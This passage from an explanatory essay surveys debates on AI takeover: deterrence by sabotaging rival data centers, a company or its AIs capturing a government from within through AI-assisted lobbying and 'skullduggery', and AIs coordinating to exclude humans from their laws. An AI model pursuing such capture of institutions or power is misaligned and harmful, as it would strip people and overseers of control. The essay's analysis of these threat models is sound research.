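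Rivals could begin with secret sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that states will have reason to do this whether or not anyone adopts Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They want governments to agree on steps of escalation and inspections, and to discuss which activities would provoke an attack, especially research in which a huge fleet of AIs designs its successors without people.

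In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz doubts that governments would act in time. Each would have to believe that superintelligence was close, and that its rivals believed this too and would risk war over it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 without interference. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks are routine work for intelligence agencies, and that analysts in the United States and China understand the stakes.

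How long rivals would have to respond is also in dispute. David Abecassis thinks AI could go from automating its own research to superintelligence within days or weeks, which would leave them no time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to set their limit much earlier, when they would have less evidence of danger and less reason to risk a war.

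Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gives in loses its project, which is all it would lose if it refused and the sabotage succeeded. Since the sabotage might fail, the state may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that continues also has to spend heavily on protecting its data centers and risks further escalation. Even if the threat fails to deter the state, the sabotage could still delay its project.

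Mowshowitz isn't sure what sabotage that delays the leader by a few months would achieve. The effect depends on the size of the lead. A four-month delay would erase a four-month lead if the saboteur kept up its own research, but it would hardly matter to a project three years ahead. Sabotage would therefore work best against a lead of months, which Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive.

*Against racing to AGI* sees some value in deterrence but expects it to weaken. As researchers improved algorithms and chips, a dangerous project would eventually no longer need a few enormous data centers. AI might also make projects so secure that hackers and saboteurs could not get in, leaving rivals with missiles as their only threat. A government might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed that superintelligence was about to emerge there.

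### Countries, companies and capture from within

Christiano thinks a large country might gain a DSA, though he doubted that a small group could and does not expect a company to. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him as saying that a major power could plausibly pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily", and that this will tend to take less time as progress speeds up.

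The government where a company operates can arrest its managers, seize its money and computers, or cut off its electricity long before the company has weapons of its own. A company is also small compared with the world economy. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggests that an AI controlling more than half of the world's output could probably conquer the rest by brute force, and treats this as an upper limit on the advantage it would need. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was less than 0.1 percent of world output.

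Kokotajlo agrees that a company is unlikely to win a war against the United States. He imagines it taking over the government from within, through lobbying and activism improved by AI, "and maybe some skullduggery". He usually assumes that AIs have already taken over the company in the same way. Small groups have often gained control of much larger organizations, and to do so they need an advantage over the organization's decision-makers, not over the world's armies.

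The history of the British East India Company supports both men's views. The company began as a trading firm, and from the 1750s it used its own army and local alliances to take over much of India. But Parliament gradually brought it under control, and in 1858 the British government took over its territory and troops. A company with powerful AI might avoid a similar takeover if it controlled the officials who could restrain it.

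A company that captured a government would gain that country's army, nuclear weapons and industry, but it would also face that country's rivals, so it might not have a DSA immediately. If the country was already far ahead of the others, as Christiano thinks possible, the company would inherit its DSA. If several countries were closely matched, the other governments could still resist, unless the same methods of persuasion worked on them too.

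### Whether rivalry among AIs would protect people

Even if no project gained a DSA, AIs as a group might leave people behind by trading improvements that human brains cannot use. Economists argue that trade can benefit even people who are worse at everything, because others gain by specializing in what they do best. Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that this leaves out the effort of training, supervising and checking a worker. If AIs think thousands of times faster than people, none of them will spend what feels like a year explaining a problem to someone whose answer will probably be wrong.

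People who could no longer earn anything would depend on what they already owned. Yudkowsky feared that AIs would easily coordinate to "cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems", so he worried about a global takeoff as well as a local one.

Hanson thought selfish AIs could live together under laws, as selfish people do, though they might need to spend somewhat more on policing. They would probably enforce limited property rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace. Humans who owned some of these would receive a tiny share of an enormous income. If people owned 1 percent of an economy 1,000 times as large as today's, they would have ten times today's world output.

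He developed this answer in *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009), which compares people in a world of far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire in. A retiree does not need the locals to share their values or want their labor, as long as the locals respect the retiree's property. Hanson thought people would be safest if the robots used the same law among themselves as they used with humans, because the robots would then have their own reasons to preserve it.

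But Hanson had also said that future societies would not enforce a system that gave most income to a few "ancients". Yudkowsky asked him to explain how a poor majority of AIs would replace such a system. If they could, they might also cancel the smaller claims that Hanson expected to survive. Workers today have a reason to protect retired people's property because they expect to retire themselves. An AI will never become human, but one that expects better AIs to overtake it might want the law to protect those who fall behind.

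The debate continues in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), an interview with the chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize. It covers the British settlement of Tasmania, where the colonists had courts and secure property but took the Aboriginal Tasmanians' land. Several thousand Aboriginal people probably lived there when the British arrived in 1803, and by 1847 fewer than 50 remained in the government settlement that held the survivors. This is strong evidence against assuming that a powerful group's laws will protect everyone around it. Hanson's proposal also requires that humans and AIs live under one law from the start and that AIs cannot exclude humans without endangering their own rights.

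Having several AIs could also give people allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each superintelligent AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. Humanity would then have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome if there were only one AI. If there were many, about a tenth of them would be on humanity's side, and people could join a coalition, as small countries do. But people might die in wars between AIs. And if developers all trained their AIs in similar ways, the AIs might share the same flaws, possibly leaving people with no allies.

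Hanson's answer also requires that no single AI become strong enough to ignore the law. A commenter on his 2009 post pointed out that the law would have to include effective ways to prevent centralized power. Diffusion could help by keeping AIs close in strength, but people would be safe only if the AIs also had lasting reasons to include them under the law.
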